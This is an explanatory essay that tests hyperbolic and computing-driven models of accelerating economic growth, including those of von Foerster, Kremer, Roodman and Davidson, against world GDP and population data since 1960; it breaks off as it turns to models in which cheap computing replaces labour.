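# Testing models of accelerating economic growth against world GDP since 1960

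## World product, growth rates and the record since 1960

Some theories of economic growth imply that the world economy should grow faster and faster. In one family of models, more people and more output lead to more inventions, which raise output further. In another, cheap computers gradually take over work that people used to do, until output no longer depends on how quickly the workforce grows. Economists test such models against the record of world product (also called gross world product or world GDP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. Yearly figures start in 1960, so they cover almost the whole history of commercial computing.

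Computing power has grown far faster than output since 1960. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones writes that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2026), which implies a doubling about every two years. This comparison understates how far the cost of computing has fallen since 1960, because it leaves out the first decade and because the best machines of 1970 cost far more than a desktop does. Over roughly the same half-century, output per American rose 2.6-fold. World product grew by about 5% a year in the 1960s, by about 3% a year from 1980 to 2019, and by 2.5% a year from 2019 to 2024. Anyone who thinks that computing or sheer size speeds up growth has to explain why growth has not sped up yet.

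### Measuring output and its growth

Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2025) defines gross domestic product (GDP) as the total value added from producing goods and services. Counting only the value added at each stage avoids counting the same output twice. If a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $1, the miller sells flour to a baker for $2 and the baker sells the bread for $5, GDP rises by $5, not by the $8 total of the three sales.

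All growth rates from here on are real, meaning that they are adjusted for inflation. World output in current dollars doubled between 1960 and 1969, from $1.37 trillion to $2.74 trillion, but at constant prices it rose only 59%. The current-dollar figures are from *Gross Domestic Product for World* on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

Output per person is world product divided by population. In 2024, world product was about $96 trillion at 2015 prices and the population was 8.14 billion, so output per person was about $11,850. The growth rate of world product is roughly the sum of the growth rates of output per person and population. Between 2010 and 2019, output per person grew by 1.8% a year and population by 1.2%, so world product grew by 3.0%.

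Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. An economy that grows by 3% every year doubles every 23 years, however large it gets. The doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where g is the yearly growth rate, and dividing 70 by the percentage rate gives nearly the same answer. The doubling time is 14 years at 5% growth and 2.6 years at 30%, the usual threshold for "explosive" growth.

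Growth is faster than exponential when the yearly rate itself keeps rising. The version that matters most for world product is hyperbolic growth, in which the rate rises with the level that the economy has reached. Write Y for world product, and a and b for two constants, with a positive:

dY/dt = a · Y^(1+b)

The growth rate is g = a · Y^b, where Y is world product and a and b are constants. If b is zero, the rate never changes and growth is exponential. If b is above zero, output goes to infinity at a finite date, 1/(b·g) years from now, where g is the current growth rate. For example, if b is 1 and the current growth rate is 1%, the first doubling takes 50 years, the next takes 25 and the one after that 12.5, so the total never exceeds 100 years. Output can't be infinite, so the curve must break down at some point, and people disagree about whether that happens before or after growth becomes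 explosive.

The capital share is the percentage of national income that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers. If owners get $40 of every $100, the capital share is 40%. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the output growth left over after accounting for the growth of labour and capital. Suppose the capital share is 40%, and in one year labour grows by 1%, capital by 3% and output by 3%. Labour contributes 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 percentage points and capital 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so TFP growth is the remaining 1.2 points. Economists tend to interpret this remainder as better technology, but it also includes any errors in measuring the other terms.

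The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms or buyers switch to something when it becomes cheaper. Suppose the price of computers halves relative to wages. With an elasticity of 2, firms use four times as many computers per worker, and spending on computers relative to wages doubles. With an elasticity of 0.5, they use only 1.4 times as many, and relative spending falls by about 30%. With an elasticity of exactly 1, the increase in quantity offsets the fall in price, so spending shares don't change. Much of the argument about computers and growth is about whether the elasticity is above or below 1.

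### World growth by decade

World product is output per person multiplied by population. The World Bank publishes both for every year since 1960, and the table takes the World Bank's figures from two FRED series, *Constant GDP per capita for the World* and *Population, Total for World*. The last column shows output per person in the United States, from FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for the United States*. It stands in for frontier growth, meaning growth in the richest and most technically advanced countries, where people cannot get richer by copying methods already used elsewhere.

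| Average growth, % a year | World product | World population | World output per person | US output per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1970 | 5.1 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 1970–1980 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 1980–1990 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 1990–2000 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 2000–2010 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 2010–2019 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 2019–2024 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
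| 1960–2024 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

World product was 8.7 times as large in 2024 as in 1960, but growth did not accelerate. World product first reached double its 1960 level in 1976, after 16 years. The second doubling took 22 years, until 1998, and the third took 24, until 2022. On a hyperbolic path, each doubling should have taken less time than the one before. Growth was fastest in 1964, at 6.6%, and the only year since 1973 to come close was 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

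World growth slowed because output per person and population both grew more slowly, but the two slowdowns happened at different times. Growth in output per person dropped sharply after the 1960s, reached its low in the 1980s, and was back at about its 1970s rate by the 2010s. Population growth fell throughout the period. Slower population growth therefore explains nearly all of the fall in world growth between the 1970s and the 2010s (from 3.8% to 3.0%), but only about two-fifths of the fall between the 1960s and the 2010s.

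The American column has no upward trend either. Jones's data for US income per person go back to 1870 and fit steady growth of 2% a year fairly well, even through the arrival of electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet. The 0.8% for 2000–2010 is so low partly because the decade ends just after the financial crisis; up to 2007 the rate was 1.6%. But even in the 1990s, when firms and households were buying huge numbers of computers, growth was 2.2%, slightly below the rate in the 1980s.

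Newer figures are consistent with this record. World Bank (2026) estimates that the world economy grew 2.9% in 2025 and forecasts growth of 2.5% for 2026, when war in the Middle East pushed up energy prices, and 2.8% for 2027. The bank describes the 2027 figure as 0.4 points below the average of the 2010s, which implies an average of 3.2% rather than the 3.0% in the table. Both averages are correct, but the bank's includes growth during 2010, the year of the rebound from the financial crisis, while the table starts counting at the end of that year. In January 2026, the bank still expected the 2020s to be the weakest decade for world growth since the 1960s, according to *Global economy to grow 2.6% in 2026* in the trade paper Freight News.

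The International Monetary Fund is more optimistic. Its October forecasts, reported in Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026), put world growth at 3.5% for 2025, 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027. The IMF credits heavy investment in AI infrastructure with offsetting much of the energy shock. KBC's *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%* (2026) summarises the same forecasts as showing a world economy that is neither simply slowing nor accelerating, with growth moving towards countries that sell into the AI boom and away from those hit by the war. The difference between the IMF's 3.5% and the table's 3.0% is not evidence of acceleration, because the two institutions weight countries differently.

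### Exchange rates and catch-up growth

Calculating world product requires converting each country's output into one currency. The World Bank's headline figures use market exchange rates, which undervalue the goods and services that poor countries produce but do not trade. A haircut in Delhi costs a small fraction of one in Zurich, so at market rates it adds much less to world product, even though the service is the same. Purchasing power parity (PPP) rates correct for this by valuing the same goods and services at similar prices everywhere.

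The choice of weights changes world growth by more than many of the differences between decades. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) puts world growth in 2025 at 2.9% at market exchange rates and 3.5% with PPP weights, using the same country growth rates in both calculations. Advanced economies grew by 1.8% that year and emerging and developing economies by 4.4%. Giving the developing group a weight of about 42% produces the 2.9% figure, and a weight of about 65% produces 3.5%. These weights are approximate because the weights within each group also change. The IMF weights by purchasing power, which is most of the reason its growth figure for 2025 is higher than the World Bank's 2.9%.

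Tests that start in 1960 nearly always use market exchange rates, because the World Bank's yearly purchasing power parity (PPP) series begins only in 1990. This probably makes world growth look somewhat slower in recent decades, when China and India were growing fastest. Growth measured at PPP is higher, but still far from a different growth regime. It was 3.2% in 2023, 3.4% in 2024 and 3.5% in 2025, and is forecast to be 2.9% in 2026.

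Weights also matter because they shift over time. If rich countries make up 80% of output and grow by 2% a year, while poor ones make up 20% and grow by 6%, world growth is 2.8%. A generation later the poor countries make up 40% of output, and world growth is 3.6%, even though no country is growing faster than before. Something similar has been happening in Asia. China grew by 5.0% in 2025 and India by 7.7%, against 2.1% for the United States, and countries that grow at such rates do it largely by adopting machines and methods already used elsewhere.

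Growth in world output per person is the only series in the table that rises. It went from 1.3% a year in the 1980s to 1.8% in the 2010s, increasing a little each decade. This rise gives very little support to a model in which new technology makes the whole economy grow faster, because that acceleration should appear first at the frontier, where growth fell from 2.3% to 1.6% over the same period.

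Catch-up growth is also too uneven to simply subtract from the world total. The World Bank expects that by 2028 developing countries other than China and India will have gone nearly a decade without narrowing the gap in income per person with rich countries. According to the Khaleej Times, 32 countries account for 95% of world growth in the IMF's October forecasts, compared with 54 in its April forecasts. When so few countries account for most growth, a change in Chinese policy can shift the world rate without providing much evidence about how computers affect growth.

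The United States is an imperfect stand-in for the frontier because it is only one country, and its output per person also depends on how many people have jobs and how long they work. However, using it keeps catch-up growth mostly out of the figure.

### Where the figures come from

From 1960 onwards the numbers rest on national accounts. Each country's statistical office adds up output in one or more of three ways, by what people spend, by what they earn, or by what producers add in value. The offices follow an international standard, the System of National Accounts, though some use the 1993 version and some the 2008 version, as Our World in Data notes. World Bank staff add estimates of their own and combine the countries at 2015 prices. (FRED labels the unit as 2010 dollars, which is out of date. The growth rates are unaffected.)

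These data are good by the standards of economic history, but they have gaps. Countries drop out of the total when their statistics become too poor to use, as Venezuela has. The accounts mostly leave out unpaid work at home and free services. Statisticians must also decide how much of a new computer's price reflects a better machine, and their choice affects the growth they record.

Estimates of world product are less reliable before 1960. The economic historian Angus Maddison assembled national estimates for the last century or two, and much sparser ones for earlier dates. He valued output at purchasing power parity, so joining his figures to the World Bank's creates a small break where the two series meet. Bradford DeLong, also an economic historian, published estimates of world product from one million BC to the year 2000. Most studies of very long-run growth use his series or a similar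 one.

Nobody recorded output in 5000 BC, but scholars have estimates of population, and for most of history people lived close to subsistence. According to the economist Robin Hanson, DeLong assumed a linear relation between how fast population grew and how much each person produced, and used it to convert population figures into output figures. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) uses DeLong's series but replaces the population figures for dates before 10,000 BC, because they were forty-year-old speculation from a single source. The replacements are estimates from genetics, such as about ten thousand people some two million years ago. The resulting series has 54 data points for two million years.

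Errors of this kind do not average out with more data points, because DeLong derived the early output figures from population. If a model in which population growth and output move together fits the data before 1500, part of that fit comes from DeLong's assumption. *Historical economic growth trends*, a study of the same series by AI Impacts, a research group that works on forecasting AI, calls the early income figures crude, though plausible. The study uses the version of the series that makes no allowance for the growing variety of goods. DeLong also published one that does, so researchers have to choose between two histories of growth before they fit a curve.

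### Why studies so often start in 1960

The first reason to start in 1960 is convenience. The World Bank's yearly series for world product begins that year, and earlier figures have to be reconstructed.

World population growth was highest in 1963, at 2.12%, according to FRED's *Population Growth for World*. Writers often date the peak to 1968, when the rate was 2.05%. The peak was closer to a plateau, since the rate stayed above 2% from 1963 to 1971. It then began a long decline, to 0.96% in 2024.

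That plateau matters because many models of accelerating growth rely on a feedback loop in which more output supports more people, more people have more ideas, and more ideas raise output. Hanson writes that for most of history, new productive abilities mainly led to larger populations, not richer people. In rich countries, people later stopped turning extra income into extra children, which broke the loop. AI Impacts cannot tell from the data whether past acceleration came from the size of the economy or the size of the population, but notes that if it was population, we should expect a profound slowdown.

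The data since 1960 are by far the best available, but they begin almost exactly when the feedback that had driven earlier acceleration started to fail. They refute the simple claim that a bigger economy always grows faster. Sceptics can say that acceleration stopped and nothing has restarted it. Proponents can reply that only people had ideas during this period, and that machines able to do human work would restore the feedback. The data are much less useful for testing that conditional claim.

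The record also starts in 1960, at the beginning of the decade with the fastest growth in the table, so a trend line that begins there will slope down more steeply than one that begins in 1980.

### Three tests that people confuse

A claim that a growth model "matches the data" may mean one of three things, and the strength of the evidence differs a lot among them.

The weakest is fit to data used in estimation. A researcher picks a type of curve, lets a computer adjust its constants until the curve passes as close as possible to the data, and reports how close it got. Hanson's paper is a clear example. He fitted world product with a sum of four exponential curves, each with its own starting level and growth rate, and got an average error of 1.8%. The best hyperbola had an average error of 10% and went to infinity in 2004. He then tried three exponentials, joined by a formula that lets each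 new way of making a living replace the old one abruptly or blend with it slowly:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a = 1, C is the sum of x and y. When a is very large, C is the larger of the two, so the economy switches at once to whichever mode is larger. When a is very negative, C is the smaller of the two, so the smaller one limits the economy. Hanson's best fit had a = 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, a sharp switch, and a = 0.094 for the change from farming to industry, a very gradual one. The average error fell to 1.7%.

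The fit is close, but the curves had many adjustable constants. Four exponentials have eight (four levels and four rates), and the second model also has eight (six plus two values of a). A hyperbola has only two or three, so some of the gap between 10% and 1.8% comes from the extra constants.

Predicting later data from earlier data is a harder test. The researcher estimates the model on one window of years and compares its forecast with data from outside that window. Hanson last revised that version in 2000, so the years since then provide this test of his curves. In his four-exponential model, the current mode doubles world product every 15 years, which would have made the world economy about three times as large in 2024 as in 2000, but it only doubled. His preferred model implied even faster growth, with a gradual shift towards doubling every 6.3 years. PPP weights would close only a little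 of the gap between forecast and outcome. So the model that best fit the past predicted the next quarter-century less accurately than extending the growth rate of the 1990s would have.

The hyperbola fails this test too. AI Impacts used data from different periods to estimate when growth would become infinite if it followed a hyperbola. Data from about the year 0 to 500 point to a date between 1700 and 2000, data from 500 to 1000 to around 2100, and data from 1300 to 1950 to the later part of the twentieth century. The first two estimates are surprisingly good for such old and doubtful data, since they place a dramatic change within a few centuries of the industrial revolution. The last estimate is plainly wrong, even though it rests on the best data. AI Impacts concludes that growth fell far behind the trend during the twentieth century and that acceleration reversed over the last fifty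 years of its data.

AI Impacts estimates that each doubling of the world economy multiplied its absolute yearly growth by between 2^1.5 and 2^1.75, which corresponds to a b of 0.5 to 0.75 in the equation above. With b at 0.5, the 8.7-fold rise in world product since 1960 should have multiplied the growth rate by the square root of 8.7, raising it from 5.1% a year to about 15%, but the actual rate is under 3%.

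When a model "predicts" data that already exist, economists call it retrodiction. It is a fair test only if the later data did not influence any step of the modeling. AI Impacts seems to have chosen the shape of its curve using all of the historical data, in which case its forecast "from the year 500" relied partly on data from later centuries. A researcher working today also knows that growth did not explode, which can influence the choice of curve even when the fitting itself is honest. The cleanest tests are forecasts published before the events they predict. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published one for population in 1960, the year the World Bank's series begins. Their hyperbola, as Hanson recounts, implied an infinite human population in the early twenty-first century. Instead, the population growth rate has more than halved since its 1963 peak.

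The third kind of result is a repair that can look like a successful prediction. A modeller sees that a curve missed the slowdown, adds a term that bends it down at the right time, and shows that the new version reproduces the whole record. Hanson lists three models from the 1990s and 2000 that did roughly this, including one by the economist Michael Kremer. All three correct for the recent slowdown in population growth, mostly by letting population approach an upper limit. The added term may be well justified, since people did start having fewer children. But because the modeller built in the slowdown, reproducing it is no evidence for the rest of the model, including what it implies about the next fifty years. The repaired model gains support only if it gets something right that the modeller didn't use in the repair, such as the path of the capital share, or growth in an omitted country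 or decade.

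## Models in which a larger economy grows faster

In these models, growth speeds up because output helps create the things that produce it. For most of history, this feedback worked through population growth. When a farming society learned to grow more food on the same land, more of its children survived. A larger population contained more people who might invent a better plough or breed a hardier crop. Their inventions raised output again, which fed a still larger population with even more potential inventors.

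The loop accelerates because ideas, unlike other inputs, can be used by any number of people at once. A million farmers can use the same crop rotation, but two farmers can't use the same ox at the same time. Doubling the number of workers, tools and fields roughly doubles output, and doubling the quality of technology as well quadruples it.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, David Roodman (2020), then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, imagines an economy with one unit each of labour, capital (such as buildings and machines), skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. In each generation, every input grows by as many units as the economy produced. Over three generations, each input therefore rises from 1 to 2, then 6, then 42, while output rises from 1 to 4, then 36, then 1,764. Output multiplies by 4, then by 9, then by 49. If technology instead grew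 at a fixed rate regardless of output, as in the standard growth model that Robert Solow built in the 1950s, the economy would settle into steady growth.

### Why any positive feedback reaches infinity

The simplest version is the equation for hyperbolic growth from the previous section, written as a growth rate:

growth rate = s·Y^B

Y is world product, and s and B are the constants earlier called a and b. B measures how strongly the growth rate responds to the size of the economy. Doubling the economy doubles its growth rate when B is 1, and multiplies it by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, when B is 0.55.

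To solve it, write it as dY/dt = s·Y^(1+B), divide both sides by Y^(1+B) and integrate from today's level, Y₀:

Y^(−B) = Y₀^(−B) − s·B·t

The left-hand side is 1/Y^B. The right-hand side falls in a straight line over time and reaches zero after 1/(B·g₀) years, where g₀ is today's growth rate. At that point Y must be infinite, because 1/Y^B cannot otherwise be zero.

A smaller positive B delays the date at which output becomes infinite but doesn't remove it. Each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the previous one, so the doubling times form a shrinking geometric series, which has a finite sum. All the doublings together take 3.2 times as long as the first if B is 0.55, and about 145 times as long if B is 0.01. For an economy that now grows by 3% a year, output becomes infinite after 61 years in the first case and 3,300 years in the second. The doublings stay the same length and go on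 forever only if B is exactly zero.

Roodman treats the infinite output these models predict as a sign that the model no longer holds, because something it ignores has started to matter. When he added natural resources that production uses up, his simulated economy took off as before and then crashed. The impossible endpoint is therefore not enough reason to reject these models. Their predictions for the years before it are much easier to test.

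### Von Foerster's doomsday

The first well-known forecast of this kind was about people. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. They argued that most animals compete with one another as they become more numerous, but that humans can communicate, and so can act as a coalition against nature. More people might therefore mean faster population growth. Their best fit was:

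N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. The formula solves the growth equation when B is about 1.01. The year 2026.87 corresponds to 13 November 2026, and "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" gives a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. The exact day, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke.

The table compares the formula with the number of people there turned out to be. The counts are World Bank figures, rounded.

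| Year | Formula, billions | Count, billions | Growth rate the formula implies, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14.4 |
| 2023 | 46.9 | 8.1 | 25.6 |

In 1975, the world had about 13% more people than the formula predicted. By 2000 it had 11% fewer, and by 2020 the formula's figure was more than three times the actual population. Moving doomsday to the middle of 2032, as the margin of error allows, and leaving the other constants alone still gives 14.8 billion people for 2020, which is also far too high. For early October 2026, just over five weeks before the original doomsday date, the formula gives a population of about 1.7 trillion.

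Population growth fell below the rate the formula required long before population itself fell below the predicted level. Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the formula's prediction in 1994. But the formula required growth of 3.0% that year, and population grew at about half that rate in the 1990s. Fast growth in the 1960s had put the actual population ahead of the prediction, and that lead took three decades to disappear. Tests of models of accelerating growth should therefore compare growth rates as well as levels.

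Von Foerster and his colleagues also claimed that, using their equation and the population figures of his own time, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30. This is weak retrodiction, because von Foerster's group chose the equation after seeing the data up to 1958.

The hyperbola is easy to modify so that it fits the recent slowdown. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) refits it with data up to 2023 and finds that it works from about 1700 to 2000, with population becoming infinite in 2030. For the years since 2000, Yakovenko added a term that replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. He chose the term to fit the slowdown, so the new curve's good fit there is expected. Its forecast already looks too low. World population was 8.14 billion in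 2024, and at that year's growth rate it passes 8.23 billion by 2026, about four years before the predicted peak.

### Kremer's economic version

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed an economic model to explain the population curve. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) describes how Kremer's model usually holds income per person at subsistence level, so better technology increases the population instead of making people richer.

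The hyperbola follows from a simplified version of this model. Suppose output is A·P^α, where A is technology, P is population, and α is less than 1 because land is fixed. If output per person always equals a subsistence level c, then A = c·P^(1−α), so technology grows 1 − α times as fast as population. Now suppose everyone has the same small chance of a useful idea, so technology grows at a rate of k·P, where k is a constant. Population must then grow at a rate of k·P/(1 − α). This rate is proportional to the size of the population, so B is 1, almost exactly the value von Foerster and his colleagues had found by fitting a curve.

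Kremer estimated B from population figures going back a million years. He got 1.22 from data up to 1960, and another of his regressions gave 1.03. The first estimate excludes the later fall in world fertility. For the years after 1960, the model relies on the correction for slower population growth that Hanson noted. Kremer had adapted his theory from a 1988 model by the demographer Ronald Lee, in which advancing technology slows population growth. Kremer's work is good evidence that growth rose with population before 1960, but world population growth had already been falling for about two decades by 1988, so the model explained the slowdown only after it had begun.

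### Roodman's model of world product

Roodman applied the same equation to output and added chance. A smooth curve has no room for the Black Death or the world wars, and it can't tell a researcher how surprising the latest figure is. His model is:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·Y^(1+B/2)·dW

The first term is the feedback. The second is a constant rate of gain or loss, δ, which is slightly negative in his estimate for the full series, as if humanity slowly forgot or wore out what it had. In the last term, dW is a tiny random push, up or down, at every instant, and σ sets the size of the pushes. Each push changes the level of output and therefore all later growth, so a run of good luck in 3000 BCE can bring all later history forward by centuries.

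Roodman chose this form of random term partly for convenience. If X = Y^(−B), the equation becomes one that mathematicians have already solved and that financial economists use, and X reaches zero when output becomes infinite. He can then calculate the exact probability of any level of world product, given the level at an earlier date. But with this form, B also determines how the randomness changes with output. The random part of the growth rate is proportional to Y^(B/2), so an eightfold increase in output should make growth about 1.8 times as volatile. Roodman acknowledges that this restriction may make the model overstate or understate the role of chance in economic history.

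Roodman's preferred series starts in 10,000 BCE, with 4 million people living on $400 each a year, or $1.6 billion in total, and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion, all in 1990 dollars at purchasing power parity. He rejected DeLong's method of deriving early output and used Maddison's estimates of output per person for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 onwards. For the dates in between, he assumed output per person rose and fell with population, so the early part of the series still mostly reflects population. He gave the oldest observations about a third of the weight of modern ones. After 1950 he used only one figure per decade, plus 2019, because he worried that short-term fluctuations in yearly data would bias B downwards.

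With these data, B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from 2019 output, the median year in which world product becomes infinite is 2047, give or take 16 years at 95% confidence. The probability that it never does is about 1 in 10^69. B ranges from 0.43 to 0.63 under other choices of starting date and spacing of the recent data. Roodman had hoped that adding chance to the model would make the infinity avoidable, but in practice it didn't.

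The estimate doesn't depend much on the exact ancient figures. Roodman raised and then lowered all the observations by their estimated uncertainty, which is largest for the oldest ones, and the median date ranged only from 2043 to 2050. He and the researcher Ben Garfinkel disagree about whether those figures show steady acceleration at all. The model does much worse on output per person. When Roodman fits it to the world average, or to France as a stand-in for the frontier, the median simulated history reaches infinity by 6600 BCE. An equation with one variable can't reproduce thousands of years of population growth with hardly any income growth, followed by two centuries of rapid income growth.

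### How the model does after 1960

Roodman fitted the model to the whole series and found that most observations lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predictions, but those observations were also used to estimate the model. In a harder test, for each date from 1600 onwards, he estimated the model using only earlier data, simulated 10,000 possible paths to that date, and calculated the percentile of actual world product among them. If the model were right, these percentiles would be scattered evenly between 0 and 100, with no pattern from one date to the next.

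The model's errors do have a pattern. World product in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the paths simulated from data up to 1700, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. The model didn't predict the industrial revolution, and it continued to underestimate it after 1820. The later errors are in the opposite direction. Roodman's paper describes the observations since 1960 as low, while his less technical account singles out the four from 1990 to 2019. He writes that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts from earlier history. The steadiness also counts against the model, which predicts that shocks should have been getting bigger.

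Roodman's B of 0.55 gives much the same result in the simple check applied earlier to AI Impacts' estimate. World product rose about eightfold after 1960, and 8^0.55 is about 3.1, so growth should have roughly tripled, to about 16% a year, but it fell below 3%.

This check is slightly unfair because it assumes that the fitted model matched the data in 1960. Roodman's curve is fitted to twelve thousand years of data and need not match any one period closely. If the curve reaches infinity in 28 years and B is 0.55, the current growth rate should be 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5%, ignoring the random term. Running the curve back to 1960 gives a rate of about 2%. The model's growth rate does triple, but it was much too low for the 1960s and is now much too high. Roodman's own series doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average growth rate of 3.7% a year.

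The predicted date of infinite GDP has also moved later as data have been added. With Roodman's series up to 2000, the median date was 2031. With data up to 2019, it was 2047. The predicted wait therefore shrank by only three years, from 31 to 28, although 19 years had passed. With DeLong's series up to 2000, the median date was 2022, which has already passed.

### Davidson's explanation

While working on a report about whether AI could cause explosive growth, Roodman's colleague Tom Davidson found that the model over-predicts growth in world product for the last 60 years and growth in output per person at the frontier for the last 120. Its median forecast for growth in 2020 was 7%, even though it was fitted to data through 2019. The model predicts growth from the level of world product and does not separately account for how fast the economy has grown recently.

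The model's forecasts depend heavily on the growth rate it starts from. Under the growth equation, the time growth takes to rise from g₀ to g₁ is (1/B) × (1/g₀ − 1/g₁). With B at 0.55, reaching 30% takes 20 years from 7%, 46 years from 3.5%, and 85 years from 2%. Davidson's simulations agree fairly well with this arithmetic. The original model's median date for 30% growth was 2043. When he made it start from 3.5%, the date moved to about 2075, and when he made it start from 2%, to 2110 or later. He doesn't claim that these versions are better, since the recent past may have been unusually slow. But they show that Roodman's forecast date is early largely because his model starts from faster growth than has actually occurred.

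Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, attributes the failure to a break in the feedback from output to population. Until the late nineteenth century, extra output led to a larger population. In the demographic transition, which he dates to about 1880 in the leading economies, families became smaller as countries grew richer. Output could still add to capital and technology, but without a matching increase in labour, they didn't reinforce each other strongly enough to speed up growth.

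The demographic transition can't be the whole explanation. World population rose about 2.7-fold between 1960 and 2024. If the growth rate of technology were proportional to population, as in the stripped-down model above, it should have risen 2.7-fold too. So part of the explanation must be that ideas become harder to find. Suppose the growth rate of technology is proportional to R/A^β, where R is the amount of research and A is the level of technology. For technology to grow steadily, R has to grow β times as fast as A. Roodman cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that puts β at 3.1 for the United States. At that value, research has to grow by 3.1% a year to keep technology growing by 1% a year. If the number of researchers stayed constant, however large it was, technology would grow more and more slowly.

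In Davidson's account, growth stayed steady because the number of researchers at the frontier kept growing while each improvement became harder, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Roodman finds steady growth harder to explain. In models where every input depends on output, constant growth almost never happens, so economists usually assume that some input grows at a constant rate. Population is the natural candidate, but American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in income per person stayed roughly constant. Davidson's explanation works only if the number of researchers grew much faster than population. It did, because a larger share of people went into research, but that share can't keep rising forever.

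### Did the explanation come before the slowdown?

Von Foerster and his colleagues wrote in 1960 that the world could avoid the doomsday their hyperbola projected by cutting the birth rate to about half, or just over two children per family. World fertility fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to the United Nations figures that Roodman quotes. They had identified the right remedy, but they didn't predict that the world would adopt it. They thought fertility would need a deliberate control mechanism, which they expected to be extraordinarily difficult to set up.

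The facts were also available. If Davidson's date is right, birth rates in rich countries had been falling for eighty years by 1960. A forecaster could have reasoned that birth rates in poorer countries would fall too as they grew richer, and that the feedback would weaken. But no growth model yet included this effect. In 1960, the economist Simon Kuznets was arguing that larger populations contain more geniuses, which is the half of the feedback loop that speeds growth up. Among the models Roodman cites, the first to include falling fertility as well is Lee's from 1988, and the most complete, by Oded Galor and David Weil, dates from 2000. By then, world growth had been below its 1960s rate for decades.

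The demographic explanation for why growth didn't accelerate is therefore mostly an adjustment that makes the models fit the data. It is a better adjustment than Yakovenko's because it rests on a change in behaviour that demographers can observe separately, rather than on a term that bends the curve at the right moment. It also explains why growth at the frontier stopped accelerating around 1900, long before world growth did, but economists already knew this when they built the models.

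The demographic transition may explain why growth didn't triple, but something else must have caused the sudden fall in the growth of output per person in the 1970s. World output per person grew by 3.1% a year in the 1960s and by only 1.9% in the 1970s, and growth slowed in the United States too. Fewer births reduce the number of inventors only after those children would have grown up. Most people doing research in 1975 were born before 1950, so falling birth rates in the 1960s can't have made researchers scarce.

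Davidson's version does make a testable prediction. If steady growth depends on a growing number of researchers, growth in output per person should slow over this century as population growth slows. American output per person grew by 1.8% a year from 2019 to 2024, slightly faster than in the 2010s, but five years that include a pandemic are too few to confirm or refute the prediction.

### Whether AI could restore the feedback

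People who expect faster growth can accept all of this. If acceleration stopped because more output no longer led to more people, it could resume once output can produce something that does the work of people. In the new loop Davidson describes, more ideas lead to more output, more output to more AI systems, and more AI systems to more ideas. A couple whose income rises may decide to have fewer children, but a company that can profitably run ten thousand artificial researchers has a strong incentive to run more.

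For growth to accelerate without a growing population, machines have to replace people very effectively in both ordinary production and research. Capital then takes the place of labour, and capital and technology can each make the other grow faster. If machines do only part of the work, people remain necessary for the rest, and this feedback may be too weak to make growth accelerate.

On this reply, the record since 1960 doesn't rule out acceleration, but the same reasoning removes most of the value of Roodman's date. His model assumes the feedback has been operating all along and doesn't represent how capable machines are, so 2047 can't be a forecast of when machines will be able to replace people. Davidson makes this point himself and gives the date little weight in his estimates of when advanced AI might arrive.

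The past value of B may not carry over either. It reflects a process in which each new inventor took about twenty years to raise and needed about as much food as the last. The cost of an artificial researcher could fall quickly, and once one exists, its owner can copy it. But if ideas continue to get harder to find, even a rapidly growing number of such researchers might produce only steady progress. History suggests that the feedback can speed up growth when it operates, but the historical record is not enough to tell how strong a version based on machines would be.

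## Models in which cheap computing replaces labour

Other models of accelerating growth start from the price of computing, not the size of the economy. If computing keeps getting cheaper, machines should eventually cost less than the people who now do the work. The economy could then add workers as fast as factories can build computers. These models disagree about what happens before that point, which is the only period with data so far.

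### A fixed value for every calculation

The simplest of these models comes from a reader's comment on Robin Hanson's blog. The post discussed *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), in which the Yale economist William Nordhaus tested for signs of an approaching acceleration in growth. The reader thought Nordhaus's model left out the progress of computers, and proposed an alternative in a few lines.

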